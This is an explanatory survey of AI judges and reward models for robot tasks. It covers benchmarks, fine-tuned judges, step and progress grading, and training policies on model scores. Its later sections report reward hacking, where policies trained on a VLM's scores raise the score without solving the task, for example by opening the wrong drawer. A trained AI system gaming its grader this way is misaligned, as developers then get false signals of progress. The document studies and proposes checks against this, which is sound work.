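Sometimes a video doesn't show whether the robot succeeded. For the tests of RoboJev-27B, Chen had one person label 200 clips, each from a different public data set. The person could tell from only 135 of them whether the robot had succeeded. A judge that gives a confident yes or no on the other 65 is guessing, even if it perceives the video accurately.

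Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the judges' errors to find out what went wrong in the reasoning, mostly those of Gemma, which writes its reasoning out. Gemma usually detected when a robot had handled the wrong object or one of the wrong colour, but it often missed physical failures, such as the robot's jaws closing on nothing or an object slipping out.

In many of these cases, Gemma's reasoning included the right doubt, but it didn't change the verdict. For a toy left at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning included the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it, but no answer, and Gemma returned "success". After a failed attempt at stacking, the reasoning included the question "Is there any reason to believe it failed?" and the conclusion that there wasn't. Gemma apparently treated success as the default unless there was proof of failure.

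Ambiguity does not explain some of the errors. In one episode, an apple fell on the way to a bowl and did not appear in any later frame, but Gemma's reasoning described it as clearly visible inside the bowl. Gemma also counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. It marked other episodes as successful although the goal was impossible from the start because the bowl was upside down.

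The researchers did this analysis informally, with no fixed procedure and on only a small share of the errors, and they state that none of these observations is statistically supported. The same limits apply to one of FailBench's main conclusions, that accuracy depends more on the visual evidence a task requires than on the robot or the type of task. The low scores on REASSEMBLE support this conclusion, but nobody has labelled all the episodes by the kind of evidence they need and compared the scores. The analysis of Gemma's errors also does not establish that other judges lean towards answering "success". RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B answer "failure" to almost everything.

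Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its verdict was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. They reasonably conclude that too little reasoning on the harder episodes doesn't explain the errors. But the figures don't show that more reasoning is useless or harmful. Hard episodes probably cause both longer reasoning and more errors. Separating the effect of reasoning length from that of difficulty would require running the same episodes with different limits on reasoning.

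### Cropping, voting and other remedies

Cropping the video might help the judge when the decisive evidence fills only a small part of the picture. To test this, Navasardyan and colleagues first gave a model the instruction and four frames from the episode, and had it draw a rectangle around the region that should show whether the robot succeeded. A program then cropped the video to that rectangle, and the judge graded the cropped video with its usual prompt. Video from wrist cameras and other moving cameras stayed uncropped.

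With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised average balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797, which is the net gain of 63 verdicts described earlier. Of those 63, 32 come from SimplerEnv, where balanced accuracy rose by 10.7 points. It also rose by 7 points on RoboArena and 5 on Robometer, but fell by 4.5 on PhAIL and 4 on a set of edited household recordings. On assembly, cropping raised the score only from 0.567 to 0.591. Because the effect varies this much, it makes sense to test cropping on one's own recordings before using it.

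The benefit depends on which model judges and which model draws the rectangles. Gemma's average as a judge was 0.768 on full frames, 0.775 with rectangles it had drawn itself and 0.787 with rectangles drawn by Gemini. On SimplerEnv, the rectangles that helped Gemini a lot made no difference to Gemma.

Cropping seems to help because it gives the judge fewer irrelevant things to look at, not because it magnifies the scene. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle instead of cutting it away gave Gemma a score of 0.784, almost the same as cropping. Enlarging the cropped region to the original size, which can't add detail that the camera didn't record, lowered the score to 0.774.

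Voting helps less than cropping. A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78 and cost about three times as much as using the best judge alone, which scored 0.76 in the same comparison. On assembly, the majority vote scored only 0.55.

Navasardyan and colleagues had expected voting to help more because the judges seemed to fail on different episodes. For each pair of judges, they divided the number of episodes both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. This ratio averaged 0.28, higher than unrelated errors would produce. If two judges are each wrong on a quarter of the episodes and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 6.25% and at least one is wrong on 43.75%, which gives 0.14. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma are each wrong about that often, but their ratio is 0.27, so they share enough errors to limit what a vote can correct.

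More cameras might help with hidden objects, but no study here has tested this by adding views of the same episodes. Among FailBench's sources, the judges score highest on RoboFAC, which has one camera, and lowest on REASSEMBLE, which has three, but this doesn't settle the question. Graesser and Xu report results for single and multiple views, but on different examples, so the results can't be compared.

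There is better evidence that a judge needs to see more than the end of the episode. When Chen gave RoboJev-27B only the final frame from each camera, its AUROC on unfamiliar robots and laboratories fell from 0.890 to 0.776. Ten frames also seem to work better than four. RoboJev-27B's base model had an AUROC of 0.900 with ten frames and 0.880 with four, although the prompt wording also changed. According to Hansen and Xu, Google DeepMind has moved from still images to continuous video for success detection in Gemini Robotics ER 2 so that the model can detect spills and slips during an attempt.

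Force and sound recordings could provide evidence that pictures lack. A plug that clicks into place makes a noise and pushes back against the gripper, even if the camera can't see the gap close. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the judges only the pictures and the instruction. Whether these recordings would help the judges assess assembly tasks remains untested.

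### Specialised judges and general models

The evidence appears to conflict on whether fine-tuning a model on thousands of robot episodes makes it a better judge of robots than the general model it started from. All five fine-tuned judges in FailBench score below their base models. RoboJev-27B, released a month later, clearly beats its base model on one robot but not on others. The table shows balanced accuracy for each fine-tuned judge and its base model.

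| Fine-tuned judge | Tested on | Fine-tuned | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | FailBench | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | FailBench | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | FailBench | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | FailBench | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | FailBench | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| RoboJev-27B | Familiar robot, all eight tasks | 0.952 | 0.881 |
| RoboJev-27B | Familiar robot, two new tasks | 0.925 | 0.913 |
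| RoboJev-27B | Unfamiliar robots and laboratories | 0.782 | 0.794 |

The FailBench comparison is fair in that each model and its base model were tested with the same prompt, settings and recordings. Three of the five models did worse than their base models by 4 to 9 points. The other two, Guardian and FailSense-Calvin-3B, trailed by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, which is a tie, so saying that all five did worse overstates the result.

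These judges' developers had reported much better results on their own data. *I-FailSense* (2025), which introduced the FailSense method, reports 90% accuracy on data from simulated episodes. That test covered robot behaviour that doesn't match the instruction, whereas FailBench tests whether an attempted action worked. The base model also scored close to chance on FailBench, so fine-tuning could not have lowered its score much. Other published figures were themselves misleading, such as RoboFAC-7B's accuracy.

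Guardian does best on the two sources from its own developers, where it scores well above its base model. It scored 0.850 against 0.560 on edited household recordings, and 0.742 against 0.578 on recordings of a real UR5 arm. These gains disappear when scores are averaged across sources, because Guardian does worse than its base model on most of the others. On PhAIL, for example, it scored 0.500 and the base model scored 0.732.

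Fine-tuning also improved RoboJev-27B on a robot included in its training data, but there is no sign that it helped on unfamiliar setups. Chen fine-tuned the model on 52,598 episodes, including 1,388 from the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. On 268 new SO-101 episodes, it beat its base model by 7.1 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 11.5). On 459 episodes from unfamiliar combinations of robot, laboratory and camera, its AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.900 for the base model. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.022 to +0.003, so the two may be equally good.

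Most of the gain on the familiar robot also disappeared when the task was new. The robot training data did not include two of the eight SO-101 tasks, unclipping a cable and placing a ring on a peg. On the 80 test episodes of these tasks, the difference between 92.5% and 91.3% is one episode.

These results are compatible. Fine-tuning teaches a judge what success looks like for particular tasks, on a particular robot, from particular cameras. This helps in those settings, as it did for the gear classifiers in 2023 and for AutoEval. In other settings it helps little, and the judge can lose some of the base model's general ability. Tests on the developer's own kind of data measure the benefit in familiar settings, while FailBench mostly measures how the judge performs in unfamiliar ones.

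Chen limited the damage by penalising the model, on some of the training data, when its probabilities moved away from those of the base model. On unfamiliar robots and laboratories, the version trained with this penalty had an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.847 for a version trained without it. The penalty may help explain why RoboJev-27B lost so little compared with RoboReward-8B or ViFailback-8B, although there was only one training run of each version. RoboJev-27B also started from a larger model, which may be another reason.

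A judge that ranks attempts well in a new setting can still need a different cutoff there. RoboJev-27B's stated probabilities differed from the actual share of successes by an average of 3 percentage points on the SO-101 and 15 points on unfamiliar robots and laboratories, where they were often too low. With a cutoff of 0.5, the judge will therefore reject too many successes in those settings. A few dozen labelled episodes from the new setting would show whether a lower cutoff works better.

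RoboJev-27B's results may be slightly inflated, because Chen had looked at the test sets while developing the model. Its practical advantage is its low cost, which Chen estimates at about $0.19 in computing per 1,000 verdicts, excluding video preparation. A fine-tuned judge with local labels is a sensible choice for a laboratory that tests the same tasks on the same robot every day, but the evidence favours a strong general model for a new robot or a changing set of tasks.

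The evidence is mixed on whether broader training for robotics makes a model a better judge. In Google DeepMind's own tests, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was better than the general model Gemini 3.0 Flash at detecting success, and Gemini Robotics ER 2 did better still. Neither of these robotics models has a score on FailBench. The two robotics models that do, both from the Hy-Embodied family, scored 0.61 and 0.54.

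### Newer models and other robots

FailBench's best score of 0.77 is no longer a good estimate of what judges can do. The benchmark included none of the strongest models of autumn 2026, and *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) reported newer scores in November. RoboGrade contains 2,301 real episodes from 23 sources. As in FailBench, the first question for the judge is whether the robot completed the task, but RoboGrade also grades the quality of the robot's work.

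| Judge | Balanced accuracy on task completion |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.897 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.868 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 0.842 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.769 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.744 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-32B | 0.595 |

Gemma 4 31B scored 0.75 on FailBench and 0.74 on RoboGrade, so RoboGrade doesn't seem to be easier. Most of the improvement from 0.77 to 0.90 therefore probably comes from better models. Cosmos-Reason2-32B, which NVIDIA designed for reasoning about the physical world, is again far behind the general models.

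The best two judges make different kinds of error. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 84.0% of the failures and, based on its balanced accuracy, about 95% of the successes, so it still leans towards judging that the robot succeeded. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised more of the failures (87.8%) but fewer of the successes (about 86%). It would be the safer choice for filtering training data, despite its lower overall score, because it would let fewer failures through.

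RoboGrade's labels warrant some caution because GPT-6.1 Sol drafted them and people reviewed about half. The reviewers checked 756 episodes that automatic comparisons had flagged as doubtful, and in 27% of those they changed the verdict on whether the robot had completed its task. They also checked 400 unflagged episodes and changed nothing in 90% of them. They could see the draft labels, which may have influenced them. The researchers excluded OpenAI's models from the test because those models might make the same mistakes as GPT-6.1 Sol and be marked correct, but models from other companies might do so too.

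Chen's tests include OpenAI's models, but each frontier model saw only four frames from one camera. On unfamiliar robots and laboratories, GPT-6.1 Sol reached a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, GPT-6 Astra 77.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 73.9%. In RoboGrade, Claude Opus 5.5 saw 32 frames from every available camera and scored 90%. The episodes and prompts also differ, so the extra frames may not explain the whole gap, but the four-frame results probably understate what these models can do. On the familiar SO-101 robot, RoboJev-27B scored 95.2%, and all four frontier models Chen tested scored between 91.9% and 93.3% with no training on that robot.

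Some sources remain hard for every judge. On ARMBench, which shows a warehouse robot handling packages, five of the best judges in RoboGrade all marked the same 21 of 33 failed attempts as successful. Across the whole benchmark, a vote of these five scored lower on completion than Claude Opus 5.5 alone. REASSEMBLE, which covers precision assembly, is also difficult. On RoboGrade's quality score, which runs from 0 to 5 and depends heavily on completion, Claude Opus 5.5 was off by an average of 1.21 points there, compared with 0.49 across the benchmark. But its error was only 0.05 on REBOOT, which also covers precision assembly, so assembly isn't always hard to judge. A source can also look easy because its scores vary little.

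Both benchmarks provide little evidence about how well AI models judge robots other than tabletop arms. Every source in FailBench uses arms with simple two-jaw grippers, and only 98 episodes involve two arms. It has no humanoids, mobile robots or hands with fingers. RoboGrade covers 15 types of robot, including humanoids, but includes only 14 clips from humanoid competitions.

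## Grading how well a robot did a task, and training it on the grade

A verdict of success or failure leaves out how far a failed attempt got and how well a successful one went. *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal* (ElMallah, Chhajer and Lee, 2025) cites an earlier study in which a robot had to pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and put it on a plate. One policy completed the whole task in only 17% of attempts, but it picked up the spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, so only the last step needed work.

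Successful attempts also vary in quality. A robot can get the nuts onto the plate but spill some beside it, or knock over a bowl on the way to the right place. It can also take a shortcut that only makes the task look finished, such as hiding crumbs under a plate when told to clear the table.

Graded scores can also work better than yes-or-no verdicts in training. *RoboReward* fine-tuned a VLM to grade simulated episodes and trained policies on its grades. Policies learned almost as well from the VLM's progress scores as from the simulator's success signal, but much worse from the VLM's yes-or-no verdicts. The simulator's signal was also yes-or-no, so the coarse scale alone doesn't explain the difference. Errors probably matter more on a two-point scale, where a wrong verdict turns a failure into a full success, than on a five-point scale, where most errors are about a point.

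### Grading each step

ElMallah and colleagues propose StepEval, a framework in which the researcher divides a task into steps and a VLM decides from the recorded images whether the robot completed each one. If the task is moving water from a cup to a bowl, the steps might be picking up the cup, holding it over the bowl, pouring, and putting the cup down. StepEval then reports a success rate for each step.

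A judge of robot behaviour can be measured both by its accuracy on each step and by how often it gets every step of an episode right. As with checklists for written answers, the second figure can be much lower. The errors within an episode are probably related, though, because a judge that misses a failed grasp may misjudge everything that follows.

ElMallah and colleagues propose StepEval as a design and report no measured accuracy for it. They warn that one camera may not show whether the water reached the bowl. Someone also has to write the list of steps, and the judge will ignore a spill or a collision unless the list mentions it.

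### Progress curves and the RoboPulse test

A process reward model scores progress throughout an episode instead of at a few chosen steps. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to turn a video into a curve from 0 (nothing done) to 1 (task complete), and calculates several measures from the curve.

Suppose the scores at five moments are 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, perhaps because the robot dropped an object and picked it up again. The maximum progress is 0.6. To measure setbacks, Ji and colleagues take the gap between each score and the highest score so far, then average the gaps. Here the gaps are 0, 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.1, so the average is 0.1. Their measure of efficiency is

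final progress × (final progress − initial progress) / total movement of the curve up and down,

with a negative net gain counted as zero. In this example it is 0.5 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.19, whereas a robot that rose steadily to 0.5 would score 0.50. A further measure is the share of time in which progress hardly changes, which can reveal hesitation.

Progress scores can distinguish between policies that rarely succeed. In a simulated task of arranging coloured blocks, the policy π₀ succeeded in 4 of 50 attempts (8%) and OpenVLA-OFT in none, a difference that could be luck. But π₀ got at least three quarters of the way through the task in 40% of its attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 6%, which is a much clearer difference if the progress scores are right.

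To test the scores, Ji and colleagues built RoboPulse, which contains 1,800 pairs of moments from 1,622 episodes. The judge sees both moments and decides whether the later one is closer to or further from the goal. Random guessing is right half the time. The table shows the share of correct answers for all pairs and for those with the smallest and largest changes.

| Judge | All pairs | Small changes | Large changes |
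|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GVL | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| VLAC | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The general models scored close to chance on small changes, while Robo-Dopamine, a VLM fine-tuned to predict robot progress, lost little accuracy. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to training on robot episodes. That is plausible, but RoboPulse and Robo-Dopamine share several developers and use the same method of scaling changes in progress, so the test may suit Robo-Dopamine unusually well. GVL only prompts a general VLM, yet it did as well as VLAC, which was trained on robot episodes. The general models in the table are also no longer the newest.

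RoboPulse leaves out stretches of video where progress is unclear or goes back and forth. Failed attempts contain many such stretches, so a judge may be less accurate on failed attempts than on RoboPulse.

A later version of the toolkit, *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), applies these measures to nine policies on real robots. The policy π₀.₅ was clearly the best, with a success rate of 17.1% and an average maximum progress of 59.9%. Among the lower-ranked policies, the order depends on the measure. InternVLA-A1 succeeded more often than X-VLA (4.7% against 2.4%) but made less progress on average (30.4% against 37.2%). The success rates barely distinguish the two, since they imply about eight successes against four in 170 episodes. How well the progress scores distinguish them depends on the accuracy of Robo-Dopamine, the toolkit's default judge.

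### Why value-order correlation misses a collision

Labelling progress by hand is expensive, so researchers often test progress scores with value-order correlation, which only requires knowing that a demonstration succeeded. They have the judge score each frame in a video of the demonstration, then calculate the correlation between the scores and the order of the frames. If progress rises steadily in a good demonstration, the correlation should be close to 1 for a good judge.

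A judge does well on this measure if its scores rise with time, whatever else happens in the video. Tian and colleagues recorded a robot that had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot moved the lid to the table but knocked it into the bowl on the way. All three reward models they tested gave the attempt high scores.

Suppose one judge scores five frames of this video 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Its value-order correlation, the Spearman correlation between its scores and time, is 1. Another judge lowers its score when the lid hits the bowl in the third frame, and returns 20, 40, 10, 15 and 30. Its correlation is −0.1, although it is the only one that detected the collision. Restricting the measure to flawless demonstrations avoids penalising the better judge, but then the test contains no collisions to detect, and a program that only counted frames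 would get a perfect score.

Experiments with the reward model Robometer show that value-order correlation reveals little about how well a model scores failures. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one version of the model only to predict progress in successful episodes. On robots and scenes outside its training data, this version had a value-order correlation of 0.93. But when its final scores were used to rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, Kendall's tau with the correct order was only 0.31. The full training method raised tau to 0.64 but value-order correlation by only 0.01.

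### Where people and reward models disagree

Tian and colleagues therefore tested whether reward models rank attempts at the same task in the same order as people do. They tested ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine using episodes and human scores from RoboArena, the multi-university comparison of robot policies. ReWiND is a small network trained on good demonstrations and altered copies of them. They ran GVL with GPT-5 as its VLM.

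For tasks that involved picking up and placing objects, the three models put 72% to 77% of the pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to between 60% and the mid-60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools. In one pouring task, the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising while nuts spilled outside the plate.

Tian and colleagues scored each episode by adding up the scores of its frames, which may explain part of the disagreement. RoboArena ends a run when the robot completes the task, so a quick success can have fewer frames to add up than a slow failure. Unless the videos were the same length, adding up the scores could have put some pairs in the wrong order even when the model graded each frame sensibly.

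The researchers think reward models give bad behaviour high scores because their training data contains too few failures. They consider the objection that the real problem is missing information, since a camera records neither force nor touch, but reply that people can judge these episodes without that information. This reply is only partly convincing, because RoboArena's evaluators ran the robots themselves and could have seen or heard things that the recordings lack.

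Another objection is that a reward model could report its uncertainty instead of learning from more failures. Tian and colleagues reply with a stronger argument, that developers can't calibrate the false-positive rate without examples of failure. They also discuss replacing learned rewards with formal rules, such as a penalty whenever the lid touches the bowl. They expect the two approaches to complement each other, because rules are easier to check but hard to write for every task.

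### Showing the judge examples of failure

GVL works through prompts, so Tian and colleagues could add examples of failure without retraining a model. Written descriptions of common failures at the task helped little or not at all. Adding images from real failed attempts improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing.

The images weren't enough for harder tasks such as using tools, where the robot may seem to make progress while handling an object badly. For these, the researchers also showed GVL how the scores should change during a failed attempt. No human had scored the attempts frame by frame, so the researchers had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and kept scores that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had. With these examples, accuracy improved by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. In one episode, GVL now lowered its score sharply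 when the robot dropped a wiper.

The examples came from the same tasks used to test GVL, so the result is most relevant to a laboratory that already has recordings of failed attempts at its own task. The comparison also did not include a condition with successful videos instead of failures, so some of the gain may come from seeing any graded example of the task.

### RoboReward's five-point scale

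*RoboReward* introduces a data set, a benchmark and two reward models that grade a whole episode from 1 to 5. An attempt gets a 1 if nothing relevant to the goal has changed, and a 2 if the change is small and insufficient. It gets a 3 if it makes good progress but misses a major requirement, a 4 if it misses one minor requirement, and a 5 if it meets every requirement. The grade is based on the final state, so a collision that leaves no trace in that state does not lower the grade.

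Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. The researchers gave these demonstrations a 5 and made failures from them in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the same video is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove".
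- They kept the instruction and cut the video off early, so that the robot hadn't finished.

A VLM checked that each new instruction and score made sense for the video. The researchers also added RoboArena episodes, which include natural failures, and converted their human scores to the five-point scale. The training set contains 45,072 examples. People checked every example in the 2,831-episode test set, whose instructions don't appear in the training data.

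The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and compared them with general and robotics models, 22 in all. The table shows the mean absolute error in points for seven of them. If all five scores were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

| Judge | Whole benchmark | RoboArena episodes |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
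| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

RoboReward 8B has the lowest error, but results vary widely between sources. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 to 1.37. These scores date from January 2026 and include none of the strongest current models. Claude Opus 5.5's average error of 0.49 on RoboGrade's 0-to-5 quality scale is more recent, but it can't be ranked with them because the episodes and scale are different.

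When the researchers trained the 4B model without the made-up failures, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. It rose to 1.075 when they removed only the shortened videos. They conclude that a general reward model needs a wide variety of failures, which RoboArena alone can't provide because it uses one type of robot.

Part of the gain may also come from the model learning how the made-up failures look, because outside RoboArena, the failures in the test set come from the same two methods as those in the training set. On the RoboArena episodes, training on the made-up failures gave no benefit, with an error of 0.806 with them and 0.797 without. RoboReward-8B also scored lower than its base model on FailBench, which suggests that some of the gain doesn't carry over to other sources.

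### Training real robots on the scores

A low error on recorded episodes is useful only if it leads to better policies. *RoboReward* tested this in simulation by training policies on scores from the base model and from copies of a reward model saved at different stages of its training. Across three tasks, the reward models' accuracy correlated with the policies' eventual performance at 0.83.

This correlation supports testing a reward model on recordings before using it. But the reward models in this experiment were mostly successive versions of one model and differed mainly in how much they had learned, so the correlation is less useful for choosing between two unrelated models with similar average errors but different mistakes.

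The researchers then trained a real WidowX arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. They started from the same policy each time and changed only the source of the reward. The table shows the success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move the monkey | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
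| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The human gave a reward only for success, while the two models returned scores from 1 to 5. On the monkey task, the robot succeeded in 15 of 20 trials when trained on human rewards and 10 of 20 when trained on RoboReward 8B's, a difference that could be chance. The difference between RoboReward 8B's 10 successes and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's two is much harder to explain by chance. These results are better evidence for RoboReward 8B than its benchmark score, because they don't depend on how the researchers made the benchmark's examples of failure. Google DeepMind has since released two newer versions of its robotics model, so the table doesn't show how its current one would do.

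### Learning from comparisons

Liang and colleagues address the shortage of usable failures differently, by training Robometer on comparisons between attempts as well as on progress labels. A developer can label a successful demonstration with progress that rises steadily from 0 to 1, but a failed attempt has no obvious label at each moment, especially if the robot makes progress and then loses it. The developer can still easily say that the failure was worse than a success at the same task, and Robometer learns from that comparison.

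Its training data contain over a million episodes from 21 types of robot. During training, the model sees two videos and predicts which one better fulfils an instruction. The pairs take three forms:

- a better and a worse attempt at the same task;
- attempts at two different tasks, of which only one matches the instruction;
- a successful video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

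The developer needs no new human labels, because the better video is already known in each case. Once trained, Robometer can grade a single video, giving the robot's progress and probability of success at each frame.

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 episodes that they recorded at three institutions and that no tested model had seen in training. Robometer ranked attempts with a Kendall's tau of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. When they trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, its tau was 0.55. Part of its lead therefore comes from its larger data set, but the result suggests that the training method also helps.

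On a real robot, training with Robometer's scores raised a policy's success rate on a simple task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% after training with RoboReward 4B's scores. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward 4B. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The scores also determined when an attempt ended, so those attempts stopped early and training reinforced the mistake.

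### How training finds the judge's errors

Mistakes of this kind matter more in training than in ordinary evaluation. A policy tries many variations of its behaviour, and training makes those with high scores more common. Suppose a judge gives full marks to one kind of failure that the policy produces once in 200 attempts. In a test on those attempts, the mistake lowers the judge's accuracy by half a percentage point. But if the failure is easier to produce than a success, training will make it more and more common, and the same judge will be wrong far more often.

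A policy can learn to raise its grade without getting better at the task. This is called reward hacking, and it requires no intention to deceive. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a simulated robot was trained to assemble a nut using only rewards from a vision-language model (VLM). The VLM's scores rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

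In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) looked for reward hacking, in which a policy learns to raise its score without solving the task. They used 40 tasks, most of them simulated. Each policy began with random movements and learned only from a model's scores. With GPT-5 as the reward model, policies reached a success rate of at least 50% on only seven tasks, and with Gemini on five. Comparing the model's predicted progress with the true result showed that most of the failures were reward hacking.

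Schroeder and colleagues' own reward model, SOLE-R1, led to at least 50% success on 24 tasks. Its failures more often came from scores that were too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from. Its training data included successful demonstrations that the researchers had disrupted with random movements. A version trained without them, but still with some reversed video, led to much more reward hacking. This agrees with Tian and colleagues' argument that reward models need failures in their training data, although most of the failures here were artificial.

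In these experiments, policies trained on Robometer's grades almost never succeeded outside one group of simulated tasks. This is consistent with its results on real robots, where the policy already succeeded 20% of the time before training. A policy that starts out acting at random behaves much more strangely, and the reward model has to grade all of that behaviour correctly.

### A measured case in which success rose too

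Reward hacking is easy to spot when the score rises but the success rate doesn't. Luo and colleagues found a less obvious form in the drawer experiment described earlier. Training on Robometer's scores increased both successes and wrong-drawer attempts, and training on RoboReward 8B's scores had a similar effect. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have thought the training had worked.

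The reason lies in how Robometer scored the original policy's attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while the average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most other failures made little progress. Under a standard model of this kind of training, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour,

new frequency of an attempt ∝ old frequency × e^(score / β),

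where β sets the strength of the penalty. An outcome therefore becomes more common at first if its average score is above the overall average, and it doesn't have to score higher than a success.

The original policy opened the correct drawer in 17% of attempts and the wrong one in 14%. The averages imply that the remaining failures scored about 0.18. If every attempt had the average score of its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts to 23%. In Luo and colleagues' training runs, they rose to 27% and 25%. The value of β in this calculation was chosen freely, but in both the calculation and the training runs, successes and wrong-drawer attempts became more common while attempts that achieved little became less common.

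Robometer's overall AUROC did not reveal the problem either. Robometer scored 0.85 at separating successes from all failures, but only 0.54, barely better than guessing, at separating successes from wrong-drawer attempts. The overall figure was still high because wrong-drawer attempts made up only 17% of the failures, and Robometer scored 0.91 on the other, easier ones (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85).

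The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues trained the policies in simulation, then ran them on a Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Training signal | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer only |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

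Training on Robometer's scores nearly tripled the rate at which the robot tried the wrong drawer. The rate was 14.2 percentage points higher than with training on the simulator's signal, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so it is fairly clear that the rate was higher but uncertain by how much.

Robometer's training on mismatched instructions was meant to prevent such errors, but it pairs videos of different tasks, which often differ in many ways besides the object. Luo and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

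### Checking for the problem before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so a developer can use it as a test before training. The developer runs the policy and scores each attempt with the reward model. A person or a simulator labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common.

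Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 attempts for this check, compared with 5,040 in one training run. The check's prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and they had made seven of the predictions before training. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby. The check predicted trouble in only one of three arrangements, where training on Robometer's scores raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. In the other two, that share fell to zero.

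The check finds only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label, so for a new task it makes sense to watch the highest-scoring failures before defining the categories.

When the check finds a problem, gentler training only delays the effect. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images Robometer graded. After each simulated attempt, they put every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, rendered the images again and had Robometer score them. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little credit, because the new images showed that drawer back in its starting position. Among the original policy's attempts, wrong-drawer failures received an average score of 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Policies trained this way opened the correct drawer about as often as those trained on the simulator's signal, and wrong-drawer attempts barely increased.

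This repair needs a simulator that can move the objects back, but no labels. A simpler rule gave no reward whenever the robot moved an object not named in the instruction. It failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers slightly and so lost their reward too.

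## Judging generated videos of robots

Some of the videos that AI judges grade are generated by a world model instead of recorded from a real robot. To test a policy, a developer gives the world model one picture of a real scene, and the policy chooses an action. The world model generates the next frames, the policy chooses its next action from those frames, and the loop continues until the attempt ends. Quevedo and colleagues (2025) built one such system, *WorldGym*, because real trials are expensive and hand-built simulators take a lot of work. Developers also train policies inside world models and use generated videos as demonstrations.

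A world model, unlike a simulator, produces only pictures, so a judge has to decide whether they show the task being completed. The judge also has to decide whether the events shown could happen, which isn't in question with real footage.

### Physically possible and successful are separate questions

*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) tests judges on both physics and instruction following. In one generated video, a robot moves plausibly but doesn't finish packing an object. People gave it 4 out of 5 for physics and 2 for following the instruction. In another, a human hand completes an insertion, but the object changes along the way. People gave that video 3 for physics and 5 for following the instruction.

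A video generator can also do well on physics overall but poorly on following instructions. Ma and colleagues used the judge they trained to score 17 generators on the same 50 prompts. LingBot Video MoE Base ranked first on physics, with 3.96, but thirteenth on instructions, with 2.64. A video can easily get a high physics score if little happens in it. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) points out that a completely still video scores well on measures of stable appearance, even though it ignores every action the policy takes.

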